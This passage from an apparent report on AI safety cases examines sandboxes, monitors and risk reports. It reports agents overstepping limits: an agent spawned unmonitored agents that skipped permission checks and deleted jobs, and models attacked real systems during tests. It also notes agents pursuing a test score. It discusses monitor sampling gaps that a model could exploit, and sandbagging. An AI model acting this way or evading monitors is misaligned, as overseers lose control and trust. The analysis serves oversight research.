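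Structural limits can also make measurement harder. Anthropic put Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, which contained the agent but also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. The safety case of a company that adopts such a design should account for both the stronger boundary and the loss of some monitoring coverage.

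## What published frameworks and risk reports rest on

Outsiders can rarely test a company's sandbox or count what its monitors miss, so they depend on what the company publishes. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which severe risks it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. A risk report is the company's argument about how much danger particular models pose now. Frameworks mostly describe safeguards and seldom commit the company to showing that those safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's risk reports contain much more evidence, but their overall ratings rest on judgement, and some of the safeguards those ratings relied on turned out to be off or missing for part of the traffic.

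### Ratings of company frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the frameworks that twelve AI companies published after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and scored each company on each criterion, with quotations and reasons. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score any company received on each criterion would score 54% overall.

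Under the criteria, a company making a complete commitment first states how much risk it will accept. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and a measurable sign that a safeguard works. If the model reaches the danger level, the safeguard must reach its own level, and the company must explain why that keeps the risk within the stated limit. The statement "We restrict access to the model's weights" is incomplete because it doesn't specify how well the safeguard must work. A suitable level might be that a hired team of stated skill fails to obtain the weights in three months.

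Containment measures protect a model's weights from theft and stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. Scores for these measures ranged from 0% to 74%, so at least one company described them fairly fully. Companies scored poorly on proving that their measures are sufficient and on having outsiders verify them. This resembles silent substitution, because the measures are described without evidence that they are sufficient. The gap is partly excusable, since a framework cannot report results for a model that does not exist yet. But companies can state in advance what result would be good enough, and every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so no test result could clearly show that a company had exceeded its limit.

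Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less in practice than it has written down. The benchmark is demanding. It is also not fully independent of the raters, because one of them, Campos, was the first author of the work it comes from. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. But seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which is harder to excuse because other industries have used auditors for decades. Auditors would normally carry out implementation checks.

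### Classifying claims and listing missing evidence

Authors and reviewers can use the taxonomy that Lee and colleagues published in January 2026 to describe the difference between design and measurement. It sorts claims into three types, which are assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based. A constraint-based claim describes a restriction on the system, so it is roughly a structural claim. The taxonomy separately sorts evidence into seven families, including empirical results, formal methods, expert opinion and data from use.

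Classifying claims and evidence separately is useful because any type of claim can be paired with any family of evidence. If an author labels both, a reviewer can quickly see when a claim about a model's capabilities rests only on expert opinion. But the labels don't forbid such a pairing, and Lee and colleagues expect the categories to overlap in real safety cases. They also propose that a government body or accredited third party check whether the evidence is authentic and whether controls remain effective over time. That check would do more than the labels to catch a safeguard that is documented but not in place.

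In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues describe an "evidential inversion". In most machine-learning research, more important claims come with more of the material needed to repeat the experiment, but they argue that claims about the safety of the most capable models often come with less. Their main examples are below.

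| Example of a claim | What developers typically leave out |
|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, the instructions to raters and the reason for the threshold |
| Training cut toxic output by 80% | The reward model and the evaluation software |
| An outside red team found no dangerous help with weapons | The test protocol and the reason for the threshold |
| The model refuses 99% of attempts to get round its rules | The attempts and the scoring rules |
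| The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | A clear method and independent access |

This list of gaps describes common practice and is not based on a count of documents. It covers only half of what a safety case needs, because all five examples concern the model's behaviour and none concerns whether a sandbox or monitor is in place and working.

The proposed remedy would require authors to list each safety claim and the material needed to check it. They would publish that material if it was safe to do so, and otherwise show it to reviewers in confidence. If even that was impossible, the claim could stay in the paper as context, but it could not support a conclusion such as "below the danger threshold" or "adequately mitigated". The rule would apply to papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, so it would not cover the risk reports that companies publish on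 their own websites.

### Anthropic's model of misalignment risk

The longest public attempt at such an argument is probably Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of July 15. Its first part assesses whether a misaligned model with access to an organisation's systems could cause catastrophic harm. The models of most concern were Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The report covers eight pathways to such harm, including deliberate underperformance in safety research, a model's escape with its own weights, and the undermining of decisions in a government.

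Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment (K) is the kind it has reason to think the model has. Unknown pervasive misalignment (P) would appear across a broad range of situations. Unknown context-dependent misalignment (C) would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind, the report considers the probability p that it occurs, the expected harm h if it does, and the fraction u of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total risk along the eight pathways is then

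R = p_K h_K u_K + p_P h_P u_P + p_C h_C u_C.

The AI commentator Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim reading. The identity is true by definition, and useful only if someone can estimate its terms. Anthropic describes them with phrases taken from eight claims, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so nobody can multiply them. Anthropic does not sort its inputs into measured, judged and structural, but most are easy to classify this way.

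| Claim | Main support | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests of whether models can reason or act without leaving signs | Measured |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misbehaviour already seen, and an opinion on how bad it could get | Measured, then judged |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, deliberately misaligned models, the training process and alignment tests | Part measured, part judged |
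| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Mostly experience with earlier models | Judged |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to limit harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Monitors, sandboxes and protection of the weights | Structural, with some measured recall |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit harm from pervasive misalignment | The same safeguards, and Claim 1 | Judged |
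| 7. The eight pathways cover enough of the danger | Anthropic's own search for pathways | Judged |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | The difficulty of doing it, and a lack of motive | Judged |

The measured inputs matter most where they support Claim 1, that models do not have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if models did have them. The company has seen no sign of severe misalignment, but this is informative only if a misaligned model would have shown signs. If it could hide them, the tests would be a case of probative blindness, because they would raise confidence in the model's safety without providing evidence for it.

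The evidence for Claim 1 is that models do badly at tasks such as reasoning without writing their thoughts down or disguising what they are doing. A model with strong covert capabilities might produce the same results by doing badly on purpose. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

Anthropic's accidental training on private reasoning weakens the claim further. The company estimates that this mistake affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5, and believes it made Mythos Preview's reasoning less useful to monitors. Claims 1, 3 and 5 all depend partly on that reasoning, so the mistake could make all three look stronger than they are.

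### How many attempts a monitor would need to see

Claim 5 includes an argument about harms that Anthropic could still reverse. To succeed even once, a model would have to plan or attempt the harm many times, so a monitor would probably catch it at least once. With coverage c and recall r, the chance of at least one alarm in n attempts is

1 − (1 − cr)ⁿ,

provided the attempts are independent.

Anthropic's newer monitor samples 25% of potentially impactful actions from its most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. If it flagged 80% of the harmful actions it sampled, an illustrative figure, ten attempts in the coding tools would have an 89% chance of raising an alarm. In the other traffic, ten attempts would have a 1.6% chance, and reaching 80% would take about 1,000. An older monitor covers more of the traffic, so the real chances are higher, but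 it receives only the model's output, not the prompts. The argument is therefore much stronger for the coding tools than for the other traffic, and "likely" is not an accurate description of both.

A model that knew where the sampling was light could make its attempts there. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps. When it asked its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, none named the real ones. This is reassuring, assuming the models answered as well as they could.

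Anthropic measured how often the monitors work. Mowshowitz describes the first stage as mostly excellent. A second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185 so that people can review the remaining cases, roughly 50 a week. In two of the tests, it also discarded most of the true alarms. Such figures are far more useful than a statement that monitoring exists, because they show which part of the system to improve.

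Mowshowitz mainly objects to Claim 7, arguing that ruling out eight pathways is weak evidence about the rest unless the eight are typical of the ways things could go wrong. The report's definition of misalignment leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy work, but much of the damage in OpenAI's July incident was incidental, done by agents pursuing a test score. The objection seems right about how much the list can support, although one could reply that a company has to start from some list and that a concrete one is easier to criticise than a general assurance. A careful answer for each pathway still does not settle the scope question.

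### From "very low" to "low"

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog commentary with the same name as the report, the main reason was AISI's hacking test on the live internet. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and models took unauthorised action against real targets in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating as a precaution.

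So the rating changed even though none of the eight claims did. A critic could take this to show that the formal argument has little to do with the conclusion. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic allowed for the chance that the whole argument is wrong, as Littlewood and Rushby did for nuclear reactors with a separate term for shared doubt. A 1% chance that the analysis is badly mistaken can outweigh all the small products in the formula if the risk is serious in that case.

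Mowshowitz agrees that the uncertainty alone justifies at least "low", and is inclined towards "medium". He points out that Claim 8 already puts one part of the risk at "low", which makes it hard to see how the total could have been "very low". He knows of no strict definition that separates the grades, so neither he nor any other outsider can settle which one is right. Whether the measured result of ten bad runs out of 122 should raise the grade by one step or two is therefore a matter of judgement.

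The report also corrects Anthropic's February rating of the risk from help with known biological and chemical weapons, changing it from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains why. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who rate the models' answers used the models without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the problem did not appear in the logs.

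Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, so the harm was probably small or zero. But the February rating had assumed a safeguard that was missing from 133 million exchanges. One test request sent through the contractors' system would probably have exposed the gap. The gap lasted eleven months because the same fault affected both the safeguard and the log that people would have used to check it.

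### Agents that no monitor was watching

The report describes a process failure involving AI use that was not monitored at all. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with access to very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use, and its automated monitors did not cover it. Because of old instructions, the agent started other unmonitored agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs.

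People found out only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists. If an agent had quietly copied a file instead, there would also have been no record, and probably nobody would have noticed.

Anthropic has since added controls that it says would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks. These controls are a structural fix that can be tested directly. Anthropic has only partly closed the gap in monitoring, which still does not cover all employees or all use of the sensitive computers.

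The report also says that filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of the training data were misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. In all three cases, the safeguard's design was reasonable, but nobody had checked that it was working. Mowshowitz criticises many of the report's arguments but thinks better of Anthropic for publishing these failures, because the company did not have to. The disclosures also make its safety argument easier to assess. They suggest that any laboratory that changes its systems this quickly should give as much attention to whether its safeguards are working as to how they are designed.

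### What METR could check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments five times. Its access differed a good deal from one review to the next.

| Review | Subject | What METR could see |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage | Drafts with and without redactions |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February report | Additional non-public materials |
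| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | The internal version of the report only |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | A private version and extensive non-public data |

In the pilot review, METR (2025) concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. An outsider with only the public version could not have confirmed either conclusion.

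METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though further analysis would have improved the report in places. METR said its confidence rested partly on weeks of deployment without a major incident. This is useful behavioural evidence because real users are more varied than any test. But several of the pathways involve harm that a model would try to hide, such as subtly poor safety research or a flaw planted in code for later use. Weeks without an incident are good evidence against conspicuous harm but much weaker evidence against hidden harm. They also don't show whether the report's argument is sound, since Anthropic could have published a bad argument about a model that happened to behave well.

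The May review was the most critical. Anthropic had concluded in February that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Their opinions are relevant because few people know the models better, but as colleagues at one company they share much of their information and many of their incentives. METR objected to the argument, which does not imply that the risk was high.

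By August, Anthropic was also testing whether models could diagnose problems its researchers had already solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would reach about 85%. Some of its older tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between the newest models.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. Anthropic planned to have certain structural safeguards ready by the time its models reached this threshold, including central logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for problems. Mowshowitz judges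 that the company is not close to finishing these safeguards. If Anthropic mismeasures the pace of progress, the safeguards could therefore come after the threshold has been crossed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the October review of the misalignment argument as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. In the auditors' ranking of evidence, this counts as reading documents, which can reveal a weak argument but not whether someone has turned off a filter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists METR's questions about the risk report's methodology among that month's topics. A METR employee came closer to performing the control again in February and March, spending three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring. The employee found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic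 has fixed some of them.

Anthropic could also veto the October review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But if a company can block a review, readers cannot be sure that the published reviews are typical of the ones written. The critical May review is some evidence that Anthropic does not suppress unwelcome findings. The November terms were better. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether the missing information affected the conclusions.

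URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026) summarises METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments of themselves, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. Monitors caught more than 80% of the bad behaviour in artificial scenarios. The conclusion rests on a limit on the agents' skill and a measurement of the safeguards, and both could change with the next model.

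### Why companies withhold security details

The public version of the August report omits the specific weaknesses of Anthropic's monitoring because the company wanted to keep them out of search engines and training data, where a future model could learn them. Anthropic redacted its pilot report for more general reasons, removing text that would directly help people misuse its models, or that was commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit to justify publishing (Anthropic, 2025).

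These are good reasons to hide a description of a weakness, but hiding it leaves the reader with a distorted picture. An appendix on protecting the models' weights lists ten controls, such as requiring two people to approve access. Anthropic redacted caveats to six of them and did not indicate which six. The reader therefore sees ten structural claims stated without qualification and cannot tell which six to discount.

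Confidential access is the obvious compromise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. This could allow them to examine the safeguards directly, as well as the company's account of them. But confidential access does not require every number to stay private. Anthropic published its monitors' sampling rates, including the unflattering 0.2%, so it evidently thinks some coverage figures are safe to release.

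### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that could pose systemic risks. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations could pose such risks. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk-management framework that meets set criteria. For each model, they must also submit a report that describes its safeguards and their limitations and justifies accepting the remaining risk. The Act separately requires developers to evaluate their models using standardised, up-to-date methods. Describing a sandbox would not be enough to satisfy these duties, because the developer must also test the model and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. It is less clear how much evidence the AI Office will demand that the sandbox itself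 works.

California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks. An accurate description of a safeguard seems to be enough for the framework, since the law sets no minimum recall or coverage for safeguards.

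A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to be vague. If a company promises only to monitor its agents "as appropriate", a violation is hard to prove. If it promises to monitor 95% of their actions and measure recall every month, regulators can check whether it did, and it risks a fine if it falls short.

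## How a safety case can keep the two kinds of claim apart

The simplest way to distinguish the two kinds of claim is to label each claim by the kind of support it has and state when each structural claim expires. Safety engineers also record reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and use safety performance indicators to track whether a claim still holds while the system runs. A standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products already requires these indicators, outside reviewers have applied defeaters to a Google DeepMind safety case, and Anthropic has adopted rules for checking sandboxes before tests. Labelling schemes for AI agents are mostly still proposals.

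### Labelling claims

Three labels cover most claims. A claim is "structural" if it rests on the system's design, "checked in place" if someone has also checked the implementation of the current system, and "measured" if it rests on a count of trials. A claim that fits none of these probably rests on someone's judgement, and the author should say whose.

A claim's label depends on the evidence cited for it rather than on its subject. For example, "The sandbox has no internet access" is labelled "structural" if the author cites a network plan, and "checked in place" if the author cites a connection test run that morning.

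Measured claims need more detail, because counts can support conclusions of very different strength. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) separates four types of claim. An exact claim covers every run, under stated assumptions. A suite count reports what happened on a named set of tests. A risk bound puts an upper limit on how often something fails under named conditions, and a descriptive figure supports no guarantee. Huang also lists what an agent is supposed to do and marks each obligation as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed.

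Huang tried this on 456 recorded runs in which an older Claude model handled customer support for a simulated phone company. One rule forbids the agent to restore a phone line after seeing a record that the contract has ended. This situation came up in 32 runs, and the agent broke the rule in 30 of them. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes because it checked only the outcome. Huang then passed the recorded requests through a gate that enforces the rule, and the gate blocked all 30.

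The rule is therefore entered twice, as unmet for the agent as tested and as established for the agent behind the gate, provided that every relevant request goes through the gate. Huang does not carry any other result over to the gated agent, because nobody has observed what it does after a refusal. This is strict but seems right, since adding a safeguard creates a different system. The gate relies on the company's records, which may be wrong, so it cannot guarantee that the agent never restores a line whose contract has ended. No gate can make an agent perform a step it has skipped, such as running a diagnostic after a repair.

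The agent also followed a rule against making several tool calls in one message in all 456 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate would be 0.66%. But the agent ran each of 114 tasks four times, and counting each task as one trial raises the bound to 2.6%. A measured claim should therefore include a definition of one trial.

### When a structural claim expires

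A structural claim needs three further entries: its assumptions, the date and method of the last check, and the event that would void it.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends attaching assumptions to the claims they support, so that reviewers can challenge them and notice when they fail. It limits this to critical assumptions, since nobody could list every background belief. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, adds an entry for what the claim does not establish. For a log, the entry would record that a logged event passed through the logger, but that the logger may not have received every event.

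The method of the last check matters as much as the date. An entry that reads "asked the network team, 3 March" gives a reader much less reason for confidence than one that reads "connection test at the start of every run".

Events that would void a claim are easy to forget because they haven't happened yet. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that developers state which changes or observations would require new restrictions or revalidation. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) proposes a system in which changes trigger revalidation, but leaves future field studies to test whether this catches stale evidence without making useful work impractically slow.

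A safety case's author may not learn of some changes. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on models that another company can update without notice. A claim about such an application needs an expiry date as well as a voiding event.

A laboratory can also test how quickly it notices that a claim has expired. *Accountable partial understanding* proposes measuring "invalidation latency", the time an organisation takes to recognise that its earlier understanding no longer applies. Staff could change a firewall setting in a test copy of the sandbox and see how long the safety case continues to list the affected claim as valid. If the claim stays listed for a week and the laboratory does 2,000 runs a day, 14,000 runs could depend on a claim that is no longer true. Feakins and colleagues cite Kelly's term "shelf-ware" for a safety case that nobody maintains.

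### Recording doubts

Expiry conditions deal only with problems the author foresaw. The method in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) adds a systematic search for other reasons to doubt the argument.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to record these doubts. A reviewer can attach a defeater to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until someone investigates it, the supporting software treats that part and every claim that depends on it, including the top claim, as unsupported. If the doubt is mistaken, the investigator records why, and the explanation stays in the case for later reviewers. If the doubt is correct, the author has to change the argument or the system, or explicitly accept the flaw as a small remaining risk.

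*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a log showing that a sandbox reached an outside server. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as finding that the connection test covered only one type of connection. The appropriate response to silent substitution is an undercutting defeater, such as "this evidence describes the monitor's design, but the claim depends on its recall". Reviewers could routinely raise this doubt when the evidence for a claim is a design document.

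Some authors report how many defeaters (doubts about the argument) they have resolved, for example nine out of ten. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this score does not specify how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The one left unresolved might be fatal to the argument, and an author could raise the score by listing and resolving trivial defeaters.

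*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's published argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both great stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one. The reviewers challenged the first step by pointing to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which got past ordinary controls without any stealth and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

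The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not specified whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or what observations would invalidate the argument. The second omission matters because developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities that the argument assumes are missing. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on release. They praised the argument as unusually explicit, which made these faults easier to find.

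### Tracking claims in operation

Reviewers look for doubts about a claim at particular times, but the claim can become false at any time. UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, therefore requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator compares a measured quantity with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false, but the claim can also be false when the threshold has not been crossed.

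Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators count events that may precede harm, such as unexpected activations of a backup system. The standard does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. For a sandbox, a lagging indicator might be the number of confirmed outside connections, and a leading indicator might be the number of blocked attempts per 1,000 runs. The Nimrod's operators in effect had a count of crashes but lacked a count of fuel leaks, which would have been a leading indicator.

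Crossing a threshold also has to lead to action. For cars, Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from lowering the speed to grounding the whole fleet, including correcting the safety case itself. An AI laboratory could decide that a single outside connection pauses all runs in that configuration. At OpenAI in June, an alarm sounded but the run continued, so it would help to decide this before anyone is under pressure to keep a run going.

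Ratiu and colleagues concede that no set of indicators can cover every claim in a large safety case. They suggest a second level of indicators to monitor the first. If harm occurs without a warning from any lower-level indicator, the set was inadequate. This check is useful, but it identifies the inadequacy only after harm has occurred.

An indicator may also read zero because nobody is recording anything. Brömme proposes comparing the number of required records that exist with the number that should exist. Suppose a laboratory's scheduling software started 2,000 runs, each of which should have begun with a connection test, and the log contains 1,940 test results. Coverage is then 97%. The figure of 2,000 has to come from the scheduler or another source independent of the log. If it came from the log, the unrecorded tests would be missing from both numbers and coverage would look complete.

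### A study that separated fixed limits from fallible ones

In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) planned their evaluation around a similar division. Their software sits between a language model and a business application that manages clients and invoices. It shows the model only the actions the current user may perform, rejects incomplete requests, prompts the user to choose when several clients match a name, and holds multi-step workflows for approval.

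They divided these safeguards into deterministic ones, which fixed code enforces whatever the model does, and probabilistic ones, which depend partly on the model's output. They planned to verify the first group with structural tests and measure the second with repeated trials. They wrote 25 scenarios and ran each with the safeguards on and again with most of the safeguards off, using the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. But they ran each scenario only once in each condition, so they have not yet done the repeated trials.

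| Safeguard | Type | Worked, safeguards on | Worked, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding actions the user may not perform | Deterministic | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Keeping changes inside the user's workspace (active in both conditions) | Deterministic | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Rejecting incomplete requests | Deterministic | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Asking which client the user meant | Probabilistic | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

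With the safeguards on, the system completed 23 of 25 tasks and did nothing unsafe. With them off, it completed 17 and made two harmful changes, both to the wrong client's records. Both times, the user had permission and the request was well formed, so the application's own fixed checks accepted it. Preventing this kind of error depended on asking the user, which Sohail and Haider class as a probabilistic safeguard.

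The sample is too small to support much. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of real use, finding no unsafe results would only put a 95% upper bound of about 11% on the rate of unsafe results. If the safeguards made no difference, there would still be about a one in four chance of both harmful changes occurring in the unprotected condition. Sohail and Haider also chose the scenarios to provoke failures, so the results from either condition can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

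Sohail and Haider argue that the deterministic safeguards do not need large samples, since repeating a test 100 times would give the same answer each time, as rerunning a type checker does. This is a good argument about a fixed rule under fixed conditions. But they also report that an early version worked out the user's permissions only at the start of a session, and so missed later changes to them. A hundred tests at the start of a session would all have passed. A deterministic safeguard therefore needs a test after each kind of change that could affect it, more than it needs repetitions of the same test.

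The third row also shows why a label needs a count of the trials that tested the safeguard. Sohail and Haider describe the deterministic safeguards as stopping 100% of violations, but the check for incomplete requests stopped two of four. The model may have asked for the missing details before sending the other two requests, in which case only two trials tested the check.

### Anthropic's rules for evaluators

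In August 2026, after Claude attacked real systems from test environments that Irregular had built, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic says it also follows them internally. Under these practices, a hacking test should by default run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. Evaluators should verify this configuration before every evaluation, so that someone has checked the structural claim against the actual setup.

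They should also test whether the design holds against the particular model. The model first studies the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants this test to run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, and for a long time, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

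This answers the design question more directly than a general red team could. But a failed escape is good evidence only if the model tried as hard as it would during a real task. It might try less hard, or find a weakness and not report it. The trial should therefore include some sandboxes with deliberate flaws, some harder to find than others, so that evaluators can see which flaws the model finds and reports.

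Anthropic also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." This instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false. Evaluators can also measure how often the model obeys the instruction in a test where a connection appears to exist. They should give the same limits to a monitor that can end the run, and confirm beforehand that the task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a workaround.

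These are commitments, so a safety case that cites them should also include the dated result of each check. A rule that staff must test the connection before every evaluation does not show that they tested it.

### Rewriting "the evaluation is isolated"

Suppose a laboratory writes in its safety case for a hacking test that "the evaluation is isolated". This sentence combines at least four claims that need different evidence. They might read as follows, with invented figures.

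1. Structural: no route exists from the sandbox to any outside machine. This assumes that the list of services the sandbox can reach is complete. In a supervised trial that ended on 2 November, the model under test spent 60 hours trying to escape and failed, although it found nine of ten flaws that staff had planted in other sandboxes. A new model version, a new service or a newly published flaw in the sandbox software voids the claim.
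2. Checked in place: every run has this configuration. Before each run, a script compares the settings with the approved ones and tries to reach an outside address. It passed 2,988 of 3,000 runs and blocked the other 12. Staff tested the script on 20 sandboxes with an open connection, and it caught all 20. A change of settings during a run voids the claim for that run.
3. Measured: if a route exists, the model usually stays within its instructions. In 300 independent trials with a simulated internet connection, it broke them in six. A new model version or new instructions void the result.
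4. Measured: if the model breaks its instructions, a monitor usually stops it before it does harm. Staff planted 200 forbidden actions, and the monitor stopped 170 in time. This assumes that the monitor receives every action. A change to the monitor or its connection voids the result.

The first two claims support the conclusion that nothing gets out, and the other two limit the harm if that conclusion is wrong. The 95% upper bound is about 4% for the model breaking its instructions and about 20% for the monitor failing to stop it. Multiplying these bounds shows that, if a route exists, the model breaks its instructions without being stopped in at most about 0.8% of runs. The two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, provided that the trials resemble the real runs.

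| Missing claim | What the conclusion loses |
|---|---|
| 1. No route exists | A correctly configured sandbox may have a flaw that this model can find, as happened at OpenAI |
| 2. Every run has this configuration | The design may be sound but absent from some or all runs, as in the Irregular tests |
| 3. The model stays in scope | The author has to assume that the model misbehaves whenever a route exists, so the limit rises from 0.8% to 20% |
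| 4. A monitor stops it in time | Every broken instruction has to count as harm, so the limit rises from 0.8% to 4% |

If the third and fourth claims are both missing, the author has to assume that any run with an open route does harm, so the case depends entirely on isolation. That might be acceptable for a machine with no network hardware, but it would be hard to defend for a sandbox that shares a package service with other systems.

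The four claims can also fail together, for example if the error that opens a route also disconnects the monitor. To check for this, staff can open a route in a test copy and see whether the monitor still receives the planted actions.

The third claim is deliberately limited to what the model did in a stated situation, and does not rule out a wish to escape. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural evidence suits claims that can be broken into testable parts, but is fragile for claims that some hidden property is absent. The model may have recognised the simulated connection as a test, so the 4% is an upper limit for trials like these and may be too low for real runs.

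The original sentence, "the evaluation is isolated", could then become "We found no route out of the sandbox in a 60-hour escape trial that ended on 2 November, and we have tested the configuration before every run since. Even if a route exists, we estimate that the model breaks its instructions without being stopped in less than 1% of runs." A reader can see what to check and which part is an estimate.

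### Control protocols

The same labels apply to control protocols, which combine restrictions, monitors and reviews. A laboratory can test a protocol by having a red team, or a model instructed to misbehave, try to cause harm while it is running. The laboratory records how many attempts succeed and how much useful work still gets done. A finding that four of 200 attempts succeeded is a measured result.

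That result applies to real use only if several structural claims hold: the logs are complete, every action reaches the monitor, and the model cannot change the restrictions. A test often meets these conditions because the researchers built the test environment themselves, but the deployed system may not. For example, when METR's testers began work at OpenAI, nobody was monitoring the reinforcement learning runs, so a recall figure from elsewhere in the company would not have applied to those runs.

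The test is also a good time to check the logs, because the testers know exactly which harmful actions took place. They can compare their list with what the log recorded and what the monitor received. In ordinary use there is no such list, and an action missing from the log may leave no trace.

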